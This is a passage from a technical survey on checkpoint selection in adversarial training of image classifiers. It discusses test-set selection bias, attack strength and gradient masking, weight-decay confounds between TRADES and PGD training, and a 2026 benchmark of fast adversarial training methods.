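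When all the data came from the same session, the wider choice raised a graph network's score by 6.24 points on the pool used for choosing. On the other pool, the score changed by −1.24 points (95% interval −2.67 to 0.26), so the apparent improvement did not carry over. Each pool was a very small test set, with recordings from just three films.

In a second experiment, which used separate sessions for training and testing, part of the gain from choosing a checkpoint was real. On three datasets, scores rose by 8.06, 7.95 and 9.08 points on the pool used for choosing, and by 4.47, 4.27 and 2.75 points on the other pool. The two experiments also differ in the amount of training data and other settings, so it is unclear why only the second produced a real gain. No fixed correction for the number of checkpoints searched would fit both experiments.

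Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, studied systems that detect intrusions from records of computer activity. They trained 40 networks in each of four configurations and saved seven checkpoints per network. Their measure, attack detection precision, runs from 0 to 1 and summarizes how many attack campaigns a system finds at each level of precision. Replacing the checkpoint chosen on test labels with the final one lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33. In one configuration, it fell from 0.755 to 0.423.

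A fall of that size could mean that all the networks got worse late in training, as in robust overfitting. To check, Moon and colleagues chose each network's epoch using the average test scores of the other 39. The results were within 0.04 of those at the final checkpoint, so no single earlier epoch was much better for the whole group. Most of the gap came from picking a different favourable epoch for each network. PGD training on CIFAR-10 would probably give the opposite result, because robustness consistently peaks soon after the first learning-rate cut. An epoch chosen from other runs should therefore recover most of the robustness lost later in training.

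Using test labels for selection inflated the scores of the two intrusion detectors but did not change which came first on either dataset. Moon and colleagues found that four of the nine released systems they inspected used test labels directly.

Training on wrong labels produces a late decline in accuracy much like robust overfitting. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports three accuracies for each method to separate the effects of checkpoint selection and late decline. When 20% of the labels in a set of tissue images were randomly changed, a network trained with ordinary cross-entropy loss had an accuracy of 94.40% at the checkpoint chosen on the test set, 91.34% at the one chosen on validation images, and 84.01% on average over the last epochs. The corresponding figures for Co-teaching, a method designed for noisy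 labels, were 93.76%, 89.55% and 89.63%. The ordinary network was therefore more accurate at both chosen checkpoints but 5.6 points less accurate over the last epochs. The validation labels were noisy too, which may explain why choosing the checkpoint on them instead of on the test set reduced accuracy more here than in the CIFAR-10 run.

The bias is not always noticeable. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses an evaluation set of only 100 prompts. The researchers split it 200 times, each time choosing a checkpoint on one part and scoring it on the rest. The held-out scores matched the published ones in all seven settings.

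Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use a similar check for language models. They choose a checkpoint on half of the test items, measure its gain over the final checkpoint on each half, and call the difference between the two gains "same-item optimism". Applying this check to adversarial training would require no new training, only a record of which test images each checkpoint classified correctly under attack.

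Some researchers still openly choose checkpoints on the test set. *Leveraging Model Soups to Classify Intangible Cultural Heritage Images* (2026) describes shortlisting 24 checkpoints on validation images, testing all 24, and reporting the one with the highest test score. The reason given is that some checkpoints with high validation accuracy did up to 4 points worse on the test set. Such a drop is expected, because choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation score favors scores that are inflated by chance. Choosing on the test set inflates the published score in the same way.

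### What a validation set costs

A validation set removes this bias from the test score but leaves fewer images for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* reports the PGD-10 accuracy of a pre-activation ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for four validation set sizes. The last column shows how precisely each set can compare two checkpoints that disagree on 10% of the images.

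| Images held out | Share of training data | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Standard error of a difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 55.83 | 83.97 | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 4% | 55.56 | 84.30 | 0.7 |
| 4,000 | 8% | 55.10 | 83.90 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 | 16% | 54.58 | 84.17 | 0.4 |

Robust accuracy falls by 1.25 points from the smallest held-out set to the largest, while clean accuracy hardly changes. The paper suggests that the smaller training set causes the drop. These differences don't isolate the effect of holding out images to choose a checkpoint, because the method also uses those images during training to decide how much of each recent weight change to keep. More held-out images should improve that decision, so the loss of training data may reduce accuracy by more than the table shows.

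Holding out 1,000 images is enough to detect a 5-point fall in robustness, but not to rank two checkpoints that differ by half a point. Choosing the worse of two such close checkpoints loses little robustness. Holding out 8,000 images would make the choice more precise, but in this experiment it reduced robustness by more than the 0.2 points that Rice and colleagues could have gained from a perfect choice.

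Training images cannot replace a validation set, because robust accuracy on them does not show the decline. When the same paper used images the network had trained on instead of the held-out images, accuracy under AutoAttack dropped from 48.96% to 41.02%.

Whether a validation set is worth setting aside depends on how far the final checkpoint has fallen below the peak. Chang and colleagues found that increasing the validation set from 32 examples to about 300 improved the chosen language model by 0.32 points in mathematics. In a second experiment, on common-sense questions, increasing it from 32 to 1,024 gave an improvement of 0.87 points. Even with the full sets, the chosen checkpoints beat the final ones by only 0.01 and 0.09 points, and both intervals included zero. In PGD training on CIFAR-10, the final checkpoint is usually several points below the peak, so even a small validation set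 is useful.

The measure used to choose the checkpoint also matters. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks on unperturbed images from CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. They calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy fell below the best in the run, as a percentage of that best. With cross-entropy training, the 95th percentile of this shortfall was 1.8% when they chose by validation accuracy and 18.3% when they chose by validation cross-entropy.

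When they also stopped training after 20 epochs without improvement in validation accuracy, the 95th percentile rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. Stopping early like this is riskier in adversarial training with a stepped schedule, because it could end the run on the plateau before the first learning-rate cut and miss the peak. Finishing the schedule before choosing a checkpoint avoids this.

### Which adversarial training results used the test set

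Papers and their code show several ways of arriving at a checkpoint:

| Result on CIFAR-10 | How the researchers arrived at the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| PGD training, Mądry and colleagues | End of a fixed schedule |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | The code stops at epoch 76, whatever the score |
| PGD training of a WRN-28-10, Rice and colleagues | Highest robust accuracy on the test images |
| PGD training of a ResNet-18 at 53.1%, Rice and colleagues | Choice on 1,000 validation images |
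| Training settings compared by Pang and colleagues | Highest PGD-10 accuracy, on images the paper's description of its settings does not specify |
| TRADES with synthetic images, Wang and colleagues | Highest accuracy under 40-step PGD on validation images |

The entry for TRADES differs from the main text of Rice and colleagues, who describe its result as relying on the checkpoint with the best test performance. The code stops training at a fixed epoch, so it doesn't select a checkpoint by test score. Zhang and colleagues may have chosen epoch 76 after looking at test results, but a fixed stopping point doesn't prove that they did.

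Pang and colleagues train for only 10 epochs after the first learning rate cut, so only a few of their checkpoints could plausibly have the highest score. Even if they chose the checkpoint on test images, the bias should be closer to the figure for ten checkpoints than to the one for 200.

In the best-known comparison in the field, PGD training leads the published TRADES result by 1.1 points, but the PGD checkpoint was chosen on the test set, while the TRADES checkpoint came from a fixed epoch. Subtracting a selection bias of 0.3 to 0.6 points reduces the lead to between 0.5 and 0.8 points. If the two networks' results differ on 20% of the test images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, so the remaining lead is compatible with a tie.

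## Which attack is used to choose the checkpoint

Choosing a checkpoint on validation images still requires an attack to measure robustness. Researchers usually choose with a fast attack such as PGD-10, then report the chosen checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack. This works well only if the same checkpoints are most accurate under both attacks.

Researchers use two attacks to save computation. Suppose a network trains on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs with a ten-step attack, and 1,000 more images serve for validation. Training takes about 54 million gradient calculations, counting one per image for each attack step and one for the weight update. Running PGD-10 on the validation images after every epoch adds 1 million, or about 2%. If half of the validation images withstand AutoAttack, running it after every epoch would add at least 95 million gradient calculations, which is more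 than training takes, plus up to 250 million further queries to the network.

### How much robustness a weaker attack can lose

Let Pᵢ be the accuracy of checkpoint i under PGD-10, Aᵢ its accuracy under AutoAttack, and gᵢ = Pᵢ − Aᵢ the amount by which PGD-10 overstates its robustness. If c is the checkpoint that scores highest under PGD-10 and b the one that scores highest under AutoAttack, then P_c is at least as large as P_b, and so

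$$A_b - A_c \;\le\; g_c - g_b$$

A weaker attack such as PGD-10 can lead to the wrong checkpoint only if it overstates the robustness of some checkpoints more than others. If it overstates every checkpoint by 5 points, the best one still scores highest. The robustness lost by using the weaker attack is at most the difference between how much it overstates the selected checkpoint and how much it overstates the best one.

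The choice of attack can also change which training method ranks higher. In Pan and Yao's benchmark on CIFAR-10, PGD-10 overstates robust accuracy relative to AutoAttack by 4.6 points for PGD training with weight averaging and by 6.7 points for LIET, a single-step method. LIET therefore leads by 1.6 points under PGD-10 but trails by 0.5 under AutoAttack.

### Gradient masking

Large and uneven overstatements of robustness often come from gradient masking, which means that the network's gradients fail to lead an attack to a harmful perturbation that exists within the allowed radius. Extreme confidence can cause this, as can a loss that is nearly flat or very uneven around the image, so that a few small steps don't reach such a perturbation.

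Running PGD for longer does not reliably fix a weak evaluation. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) reports that one network had 56.15% accuracy under 1,000 steps of PGD and 55.37% under 50 steps repeated from 1,000 random starts. Its accuracy was 50.88% under AutoAttack and 51.40% under 100 steps of GAMA-PGD, a variant with a different loss. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress, while Auto-PGD continues to improve.

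Gowal and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy with MART, a relative of TRADES that treats correctly and incorrectly classified training images differently. Their WRN-70-16, trained with MART and extra unlabelled images, scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under a stronger suite of attacks. The suite combined two versions of Auto-PGD with an attack aimed at each wrong class in turn. Because both scores are for the same trained network, they show how far PGD can overstate robustness but don't show that using it for selection led to the wrong checkpoint. They still recommend strong attacks on the validation images used for early stopping, as well as on the test images. For early stopping in their own runs, they used 40-step PGD on 1,024 validation images.

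Masking can also depend on the attack used in training. Gowal and colleagues replaced cross-entropy in the training attack with a margin loss, the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. The resulting network was more accurate than one from ordinary PGD training under 40-step PGD with the same margin loss (54.72% vs. 53.87%), but less accurate under the stronger suite (48.79% vs. 50.80%). Networks may learn to resist the loss they were trained against, so an attack with a different loss is safer for validation.

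Even Auto-PGD can overestimate robustness when it uses only cross-entropy. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 with methods that try to move the decision boundary away from the images. One network scored 49.26% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.13% under AutoAttack. A network trained with DyART, a more elaborate method, scored 33.52% and 33.24% under the same attacks. Choosing between them by the Auto-PGD score alone would have selected the first network, which has almost no robustness.

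### Stopping the training attack early

"Early stopping" can also refer to cutting short the attack used during training. In the version Pang and colleagues tested, the attack on a training image ends soon after the network first misclassifies the image, instead of always taking all its steps. A tolerance sets how many extra steps the attack may take after that, and the schedule raises this tolerance by one at each of two chosen epochs.

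The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They chose every checkpoint by its PGD-10 accuracy.

| Training attack | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes all its steps | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Stops early, tolerance raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| Stops early, tolerance raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| Stops early, tolerance raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |

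Stopping the attack early raises clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowers robust accuracy by 0.4 to 0.9 points under PGD-10 but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, so the trade looks better under PGD-10. Which of the three early-stopping schedules is best also depends on the evaluation attack, although the differences are only about half a point.

Pang and colleagues' results for label smoothing, which makes the training labels less confident, also differed by attack. For a WRN-34-10, PGD-10 accuracy was highest at a smoothing level of 0.4, the strongest they tried, while AutoAttack accuracy was highest at 0.2. Choosing the level with either attack would lower accuracy under the other by only about 0.3 points, so PGD-10 is adequate here.

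### Collapsed checkpoints that look robust

A weak selection attack is far more harmful when catastrophic overfitting occurs, a sudden collapse in robustness that can happen in single-step training. In Pan's FGSM runs, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 45% to 0.5% within an epoch, while accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86%. Choosing the checkpoint with the three-step attack would have meant keeping a collapsed network instead of a robust one. The training loss hardly changed, so monitoring it would not have revealed the collapse either.

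PGD-10 detects this collapse but misses others. In one run of a variant of Pan's single-step method, the checkpoint chosen by PGD-10 had 43.2% PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images but only 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. Pan's cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD would have revealed the collapse, because it is 1 when the directions match and was only 0.055 for this checkpoint. Pan suggests multiplying PGD-10 accuracy by this cosine when ranking checkpoints, which would lower the collapsed checkpoint's score from 0.432 to 0.024.

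Another collapsed run passed both checks. Its validation accuracy under PGD-10 was 59.2% and its cosine was 0.854, but its test accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan concludes that the network had memorized the validation distribution and that no measurement on validation images could reveal the problem. The evidence does not establish this, because the validation and test figures come from different attacks as well as different images. Gradient masking could explain much of the gap, and running AutoAttack on the validation images would settle the question. The run's clean accuracy was also a warning sign, at 92.6% compared with about 80% in runs that did not collapse.

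Such failures can distort a benchmark average. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, the single-step method ELLE averaged 50.74% accuracy under PGD-10 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.46 points, but 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Each checkpoint had the highest PGD-10 accuracy on validation images in its run.

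### Direct tests within a run

A direct test would be to run AutoAttack on every checkpoint of a run and check whether the one with the highest accuracy also has the highest accuracy under PGD. Few such tests exist, and published results rarely include AutoAttack accuracy for more than two checkpoints per run.

Yan and colleagues provide a partial test. They attacked the best and final checkpoints of each run with 100-step PGD and with the stronger attack used for their main results, either Auto-PGD or AutoAttack. The table covers their convolutional networks trained against l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 with two of the optimizers, SGD and Muon. Each cell gives the result for the best checkpoint, then the final one.

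| Network and optimizer | 100-step PGD (%) | Stronger attack (%) | Overstatement by PGD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation ResNet-18, SGD | 48.07 → 43.78 | 45.81 → 41.73 | 2.3 → 2.1 |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18, Muon | 47.03 → 45.12 | 43.86 → 43.68 | 3.2 → 1.4 |
| WRN-34-10, SGD | 46.53 → 38.68 | 44.11 → 37.23 | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| WRN-34-10, Muon | 49.41 → 44.81 | 46.71 → 43.81 | 2.7 → 1.0 |
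| WRN-34-20, SGD | 45.13 → 40.13 | 41.12 → 39.17 | 4.0 → 1.0 |
| WRN-34-20, Muon | 49.71 → 47.71 | 46.58 → 46.76 | 3.1 → 1.0 |

In five of the six runs, the same checkpoint is more robust under both attacks. In the sixth, the best checkpoint is 2.0 points ahead under PGD, while the final one is 0.2 points ahead under the stronger attack, which is effectively a tie. Using PGD to choose between the two checkpoints in each run would have sacrificed almost no robustness.

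However, PGD exaggerates the decline in robustness in all six runs, because it overestimates the robustness of the best checkpoint by more than that of the final one. For the WRN-34-20 trained with SGD, robustness falls 5.0 points under PGD and 2.0 under the stronger attack. The cause is unclear, and two of the three corresponding AdamW runs show the opposite pattern. The measured size of robust overfitting therefore depends on the attack, even when both attacks select the same checkpoint.

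Pan's analysis of individual images also supports using PGD when gradients are not masked. PGD with 20 steps and five random starts ranked 500 validation images by difficulty in almost the same order as AutoAttack (Kendall coefficient 0.984). Because this result concerns the difficulty of images, it is only indirect evidence about which checkpoint is best.

A reasonable compromise is to run PGD-10 after every epoch and a stronger attack on the few checkpoints that score highest. In the example at the start of this section, running AutoAttack's two Auto-PGD attacks on five checkpoints would add about 5% to the training compute. AutoAttack's other two attacks changed the result by at most 0.02 points on Pan's networks, but the gradient-free Square Attack may also be needed on a network with masked gradients. With only 1,000 validation images, this extra check is mainly useful for rejecting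 collapsed checkpoints.

### Clean accuracy, robust loss and robust accuracy

Selecting by clean accuracy takes the least compute, but clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. It usually keeps rising while robust accuracy falls, so it tends to favour late checkpoints. Brooks and colleagues measured the effect of selecting by clean accuracy among DyART networks trained with different settings. The network with the highest clean validation accuracy scored 84.89% on clean test images and 0.01% under AutoAttack. The network with the highest validation accuracy under Auto-PGD scored 72.81% on clean test images and 33.24% under AutoAttack.

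Reusing a fixed set of attacked images has a similar problem. Yan and colleagues perturbed test images to fool an undefended ResNet-18, then tested their robust networks on them. For the WRN-34-10 trained with SGD, accuracy on these images rose from 76.38% at the best checkpoint to 79.48% at the final one, while accuracy under direct attack fell by 6.9 points. Images made to fool an earlier checkpoint of the same run would probably be harder to classify, but a fair comparison requires a new attack on each checkpoint.

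Robust loss, the average cross-entropy on attacked validation images, can be used to detect robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that it rises on unseen images while it falls on the training images. But the checkpoint with the lowest robust loss may not have the highest robust accuracy, because the loss also depends on how confident the model is in its predictions.

Suppose one checkpoint classifies 50 of 100 attacked images correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.6 on those images and 0.3 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.86. A later checkpoint classifies 55 correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.8 on those and 0.05 on the rest. Its average loss is higher, at 1.47, because it gives the correct class a much lower probability on the images it gets wrong. Selecting by loss would keep the first checkpoint, although the second is correct more often.

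In Apicella and colleagues' experiments with ordinary training, choosing a checkpoint by accuracy after a full run also tended to work better than choosing it by loss, although no measure was best in every setting. If the published result is robust accuracy, the natural measure for choosing the checkpoint is robust accuracy on validation images, under an attack strong enough to expose gradient masking.

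### Several types of perturbation

When a network needs to resist more than one type of perturbation, Yan and colleagues recommend choosing its checkpoint by union accuracy, the share of images it classifies correctly under every type of attack considered. In their WRN-34-20 run with Muon, l-infinity accuracy fell by only 2 points, but l1 robustness collapsed and union accuracy fell from 39.15% to 11.10%.

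Yan and colleagues did not follow this advice in their main experiments. They chose every checkpoint by l-infinity accuracy, even for networks trained only against l1 attacks. For a WRN-34-10 trained with SGD against l1 attacks, the chosen checkpoint had 33.27% l1 accuracy, compared with 51.04% for the final checkpoint, and 47.59% clean accuracy, compared with 83.90%. The chosen checkpoint was more accurate only under l-infinity attacks, with 19.39% compared with 16.80%.

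Selecting by union accuracy would not have corrected that choice, since union accuracy was also 19.39% at the chosen checkpoint and 16.80% at the final one. It cannot exceed accuracy under the most damaging attack, here the l-infinity attack. Union accuracy is the right measure for a network that must withstand all the listed attacks, but a network meant to resist only l1 attacks needs a checkpoint chosen by l1 accuracy.

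## Early-stopped PGD training against newer methods

Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone lets PGD training match the gains of "virtually all recent algorithmic improvements". If they were right, earlier PGD training did worse mainly because of the choice of checkpoint, and the methods that claimed to improve on it had added little. In later comparisons that used the same settings for both methods, TRADES still scored 1 to 2 points higher than PGD training, a much smaller lead than the published one.

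### What the 2020 claim rests on

The claim rests mainly on one comparison. Rice and colleagues measured 57.7% accuracy for early-stopped PGD training under the 20-step attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the published 56.6% for TRADES. They report using the same architecture, and they chose the PGD checkpoint using the test images.

The paper names four improvements that early stopping can match: TRADES; logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to related images; feature denoising, which adds filtering layers inside the network; and matrix estimation, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs them. The main text reports a rerun of TRADES only, and it gives no published accuracy for the other three. For logit pairing, the paper cites a critique arguing that the method can fool gradient-based attacks.

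At least one of the three, matrix estimation combined with adversarial training, needed no matching. Croce and Hein tested it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy from the published 52.8% to 26.3%.

### The AutoAttack ranking

Croce and Hein also tested the early-stopped network independently, in a ranking of 25 CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. The network, released by Rice and colleagues, came fourth, with 53.42%. The three networks above it all used data from outside CIFAR-10, two by training on additional images and one by starting from pre-trained weights. The next best network without such data used the 2019 method by Qin and colleagues and reached 52.84%. The original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues came tenth, with 44.04%.

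Fifteen networks ranked below that original one. A few came from methods designed to save computation, such as the FGSM training of Wong and colleagues, which scored 43.21%. Others came from methods whose published results looked much better than those of PGD training until a stronger attack was used, which lowered one from 66.9% to 26.93%. Early stopping does not explain these rankings, because the methods were weaker than PGD training even at the end of its schedule.

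TRADES appears in a separate list because its network was built for a radius of 0.031 instead of 8/255. It scored 53.08%, 0.34 points below the early-stopped network. Its test was slightly easier, since a radius of 0.031 is about 7.9 colour levels rather than 8. Its accuracy falls 32 points between clean images and the full attack. If that loss grows evenly with the radius, the extra tenth of a level would lower its score by about 0.4 points. That difference and the sampling error on 10,000 images are each about as large as the 0.34-point gap.

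The two networks also differ in size. Gowal and colleagues imply that the network Rice and colleagues released is a WRN-34-20, which has 186 million parameters and is twice as wide as the WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues report for TRADES. Croce and Hein list its published accuracy as 58%, which also fits a wide network better than it fits the headline figures of 57.7% and 56.8%. In a later set of experiments with PGD training, a WRN-34-20 scored 1.1 points higher than a WRN-34-10 under AutoAttack. In another, it scored 2.1 points higher than a WRN-28-10 under a similar suite of attacks. TRADES would therefore probably have scored higher if the networks had been the same size.

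The CIFAR-100 weights that Rice and colleagues released probably came from late in the run, not from the best checkpoint. Croce and Hein measured 18.95% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 9.2 points below the published 28.1%. The stronger attack does not seem to explain the gap, because the network scored only 20.57% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and in Pan and Yao's benchmark, moving from ten to 50 PGD steps lowers the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks by less than a point on CIFAR-100. The final checkpoints in the original paper fit much better, averaging 21.4% robust accuracy and 54.1% clean accuracy. The network that Croce and Hein tested had 53.83% clean accuracy, compared with 52.7% for the best checkpoint.

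Gowal and colleagues then used this entry as a baseline. They give its 18.95% as the previous best result on CIFAR-100 without extra data and report 30.03% for their own network, an improvement of 11.1 points. Much of that improvement comes from comparing a WRN-70-16 with a ResNet-18. If the ResNet-18 was also trained past its peak robust accuracy, several of the 11 points come from robust overfitting in the baseline.

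### Weight decay as a confound

In the slides for a conference talk, Pang and colleagues discuss three earlier papers that compared TRADES with PGD training on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues found that TRADES did better, Rice and colleagues found that PGD training did, and Gowal and colleagues again found that TRADES did. Pang and colleagues conclude that none of them was wrong, because the three papers had used different amounts of weight decay.

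Weight decay with strength λ adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Zhang and colleagues used λ = 0.0002 for both methods, and Gowal and colleagues used 0.0005 for both. Rice and colleagues used 0.0005 for PGD training but ran TRADES from its public code, which sets λ to 0.0002.

Pang and colleagues found that small differences in weight decay change robust accuracy by several points. When they trained a WRN-34-10 with PGD, accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.43% with a weight decay of 0.0001, 48.72% with 0.0002 and 52.19% with 0.0005. Clean accuracy stayed between 85.9% and 86.1%, so the loss of robustness was not visible in it. Weaker weight decay also makes robust overfitting start earlier, but early stopping does not remove the difference. The figures already come from the checkpoints with the highest PGD-10 accuracy,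 and 0.0005 remained better when Pang and colleagues cut the learning rate earlier, before overfitting began.

Pang and colleagues write that the stronger weight decay also improved TRADES, by about 4 points under AutoAttack. In the six pairs of runs that differ only in weight decay, the gain ranges from 2.0 to 3.8 points, so their figure matches the largest gain.

Their runs are enough to reconstruct all three comparisons. The table shows TRADES's lead over PGD training in percentage points, calculated from networks that share every listed setting except weight decay.

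| Weight decay, PGD training | Weight decay, TRADES | Paper that used this pairing | WRN-34-10, PGD-10 | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0002 | Zhang and colleagues | +2.52 | +2.22 | +2.15 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0002 | Rice and colleagues | −2.00 | −1.25 | −2.08 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | Gowal and colleagues | +0.81 | +1.64 | +0.96 |

The unequal pairing reverses the ranking on both networks and under both attacks. It also closely reproduces the result of Rice and colleagues, who found TRADES 1.8 points behind PGD training under PGD-10. The confound is large enough to account for that whole gap.

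Early stopping still matters in the original comparison. TRADES was published with a 9.6-point lead over the network of Mądry and colleagues, and both used the weaker decay. With that decay and a checkpoint near the peak for both methods, the lead is about 2 points. Rice and colleagues were right that the published gap mostly reflected a poor baseline, but they gave their own baseline an advantage that TRADES lacked.

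Other settings matter less, or matter only if changed carelessly. One is the choice of statistics for batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance. When generating training attacks, Rice and colleagues used statistics from the current batch, while the TRADES code uses stored averages. Across six architectures, stored averages raised clean accuracy by about 1 to 2 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34 points. Increasing the learning rate gradually at the start of training also had little effect.

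Changing the batch size is riskier. When Pang and colleagues raised it from 128 to 512 on a WRN-34-10 and left the learning rate alone, PGD-10 accuracy fell from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion brought it back to 55.49%. The choice of optimizer can lower accuracy by a similar amount. On a ResNet-18 with a stepped schedule, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.51% with the usual SGD and 42.39% with AdamW. Either mistake in a baseline would create an apparent gain larger than the advantage of TRADES.

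These are single runs on one dataset, and Pang and colleagues caution that the best values may not carry over to other datasets. The direction of the weight-decay effect is better supported, since it appears in every matched pair for PGD training and TRADES. It also appears in two faster methods they tested, at 1.1 and 1.4 points.

### TRADES and MART with equal settings

Gowal and colleagues ran the most careful comparison of the losses themselves. They trained a WRN-28-10 for 200 epochs with the same weight decay for every method, chose checkpoints on validation images, and tested with a suite about as strong as AutoAttack. PGD training reached 50.80% robust accuracy, TRADES 51.91% and MART 51.93%.

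The three figures are not quite the same kind of number. The one for PGD training is the mean of ten runs, with a spread of 0.23 points. For each other setting, the protocol was to train two networks and keep the one with the higher validation accuracy. If validation always identified the better of two networks, the expected advantage would be

$$\frac{0.23}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 0.13 \text{ points}$$

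The validation set had only 1,024 images, too few to reliably distinguish networks that differ by a few tenths of a point, so the real advantage was probably nearer 0.03 points. That advantage explains almost none of the 1.1-point lead.

Sampling error is a more serious concern. If the TRADES and PGD networks disagree on 20% of the test images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points, and the lead is 2.5 times that. Pang and colleagues found a similar lead with separately trained networks, so it is probably not due to chance variation in training. But both groups used the same 10,000 test images, so any quirk of those images would affect both results.

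With 500,000 added images labelled by another classifier, TRADES still leads PGD training by 1.0 point (59.45% against 58.41%), but MART gains less and reaches only 58.25%, slightly below PGD training. MART's advantage therefore depends on the data.

Gowal and colleagues also varied the loss the attack maximizes during training, separately from the loss the network minimizes. They measured all robust accuracies below with their strong attack suite.

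| Loss the network minimizes | Loss the attack maximizes | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Robust with extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (PGD training) | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| Cross-entropy | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 88.21 | 48.53 | 56.89 |
| Cross-entropy | Margin | 85.12 | 48.79 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 52.76 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | Kullback–Leibler divergence (standard) | 82.74 | 51.91 | 59.45 |
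| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 51.28 | 57.82 |

With any attack loss, the TRADES loss produces the more robust network, by 2.0 to 3.4 points without extra images and 0.6 to 2.6 points with them, but the network's clean accuracy is always lower. Part of the difference between PGD training and TRADES may therefore be a different balance between clean and robust accuracy, which other settings can also shift.

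The training radius is one of these. When Gowal and colleagues trained with PGD at 9.6/255 but still tested at 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 50.80% to 51.81%. That is 0.1 points below TRADES, with clean accuracy 0.9 points above it. They write that TRADES did not gain in the same way from a larger radius, perhaps because it already balances clean and robust accuracy. With the extra images, PGD training at the larger radius reached only 58.77%, 0.7 points below TRADES. So PGD training can match TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone, but it needs a tuned radius as well as early stopping.

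The choice of test attack also contributed to the disagreement. Under 40 steps of PGD with a margin loss, PGD training scored 53.87% and TRADES 53.85%. Under the stronger suite, PGD training lost 3.1 points and TRADES only 1.9. Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 networks show the same pattern when both methods use the stronger weight decay, with PGD training losing 4.4 points between PGD-10 and AutoAttack and TRADES losing 3.6. A weak attack therefore favors PGD training over TRADES by about a point, which is as large as the lead Rice and colleagues reported over the published TRADES result.

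### Fast methods in the 2026 benchmark

Pan and Yao's FastAT Benchmark, from April 2026, extends the comparison to methods that did not exist in 2020. It covers 19 methods besides PGD training, nearly all of which save time by replacing the multi-step training attack with a single step. Every method trains a ResNet-18 (a pre-activation ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet) with three random seeds and the same schedule and checkpoint rule.

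The table shows mean accuracy under AutoAttack for some of these methods. NuAT and LIET are single-step methods. NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and LIET removes label information during training. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients saved earlier in training. FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10. The last row shows a later method by Pan, tested with the same protocol.

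| Method | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) | Training time on CIFAR-10 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.33 | 21.44 | 17.04 | 116 |
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.49 | 26.90 | 19.77 | 117 |
| NuAT | 50.10 | 14.41 | 10.20 | 49 |
| LIET | 49.99 | 26.64 | 19.88 | 43 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 | 26.29 | 19.55 | 44 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 | 26.20 | 18.74 | 30 |
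| Basic FGSM training | 37.28 | 16.62 | 14.87 | 33 |
| Pan's later method | 50.45 | 27.15 | 20.47 | 63 |

Whether other methods beat PGD training depends on whether the PGD baseline uses weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 other methods beat plain PGD training, but none beats PGD training with weight averaging. On CIFAR-100, 13 beat the plain version and none beats the averaged one. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET beats the averaged version by 0.11 points, which is less than the variation between seeds.

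Pan and Yao state that every method in the benchmark uses label smoothing and weight averaging, which evaluates a running average of the weights. They do not explain why PGD training then has two rows, one plain and one with weight averaging. Judging by its memory use, the plain row is probably the only one in the benchmark that did not use averaging. On CIFAR-10 it needs 1.30 GB, while PGD training with weight averaging and basic FGSM training each need 1.39 GB. The same gap of about 0.09 GB appears on both other datasets, and it is roughly what storing and updating a second set of weights could require.

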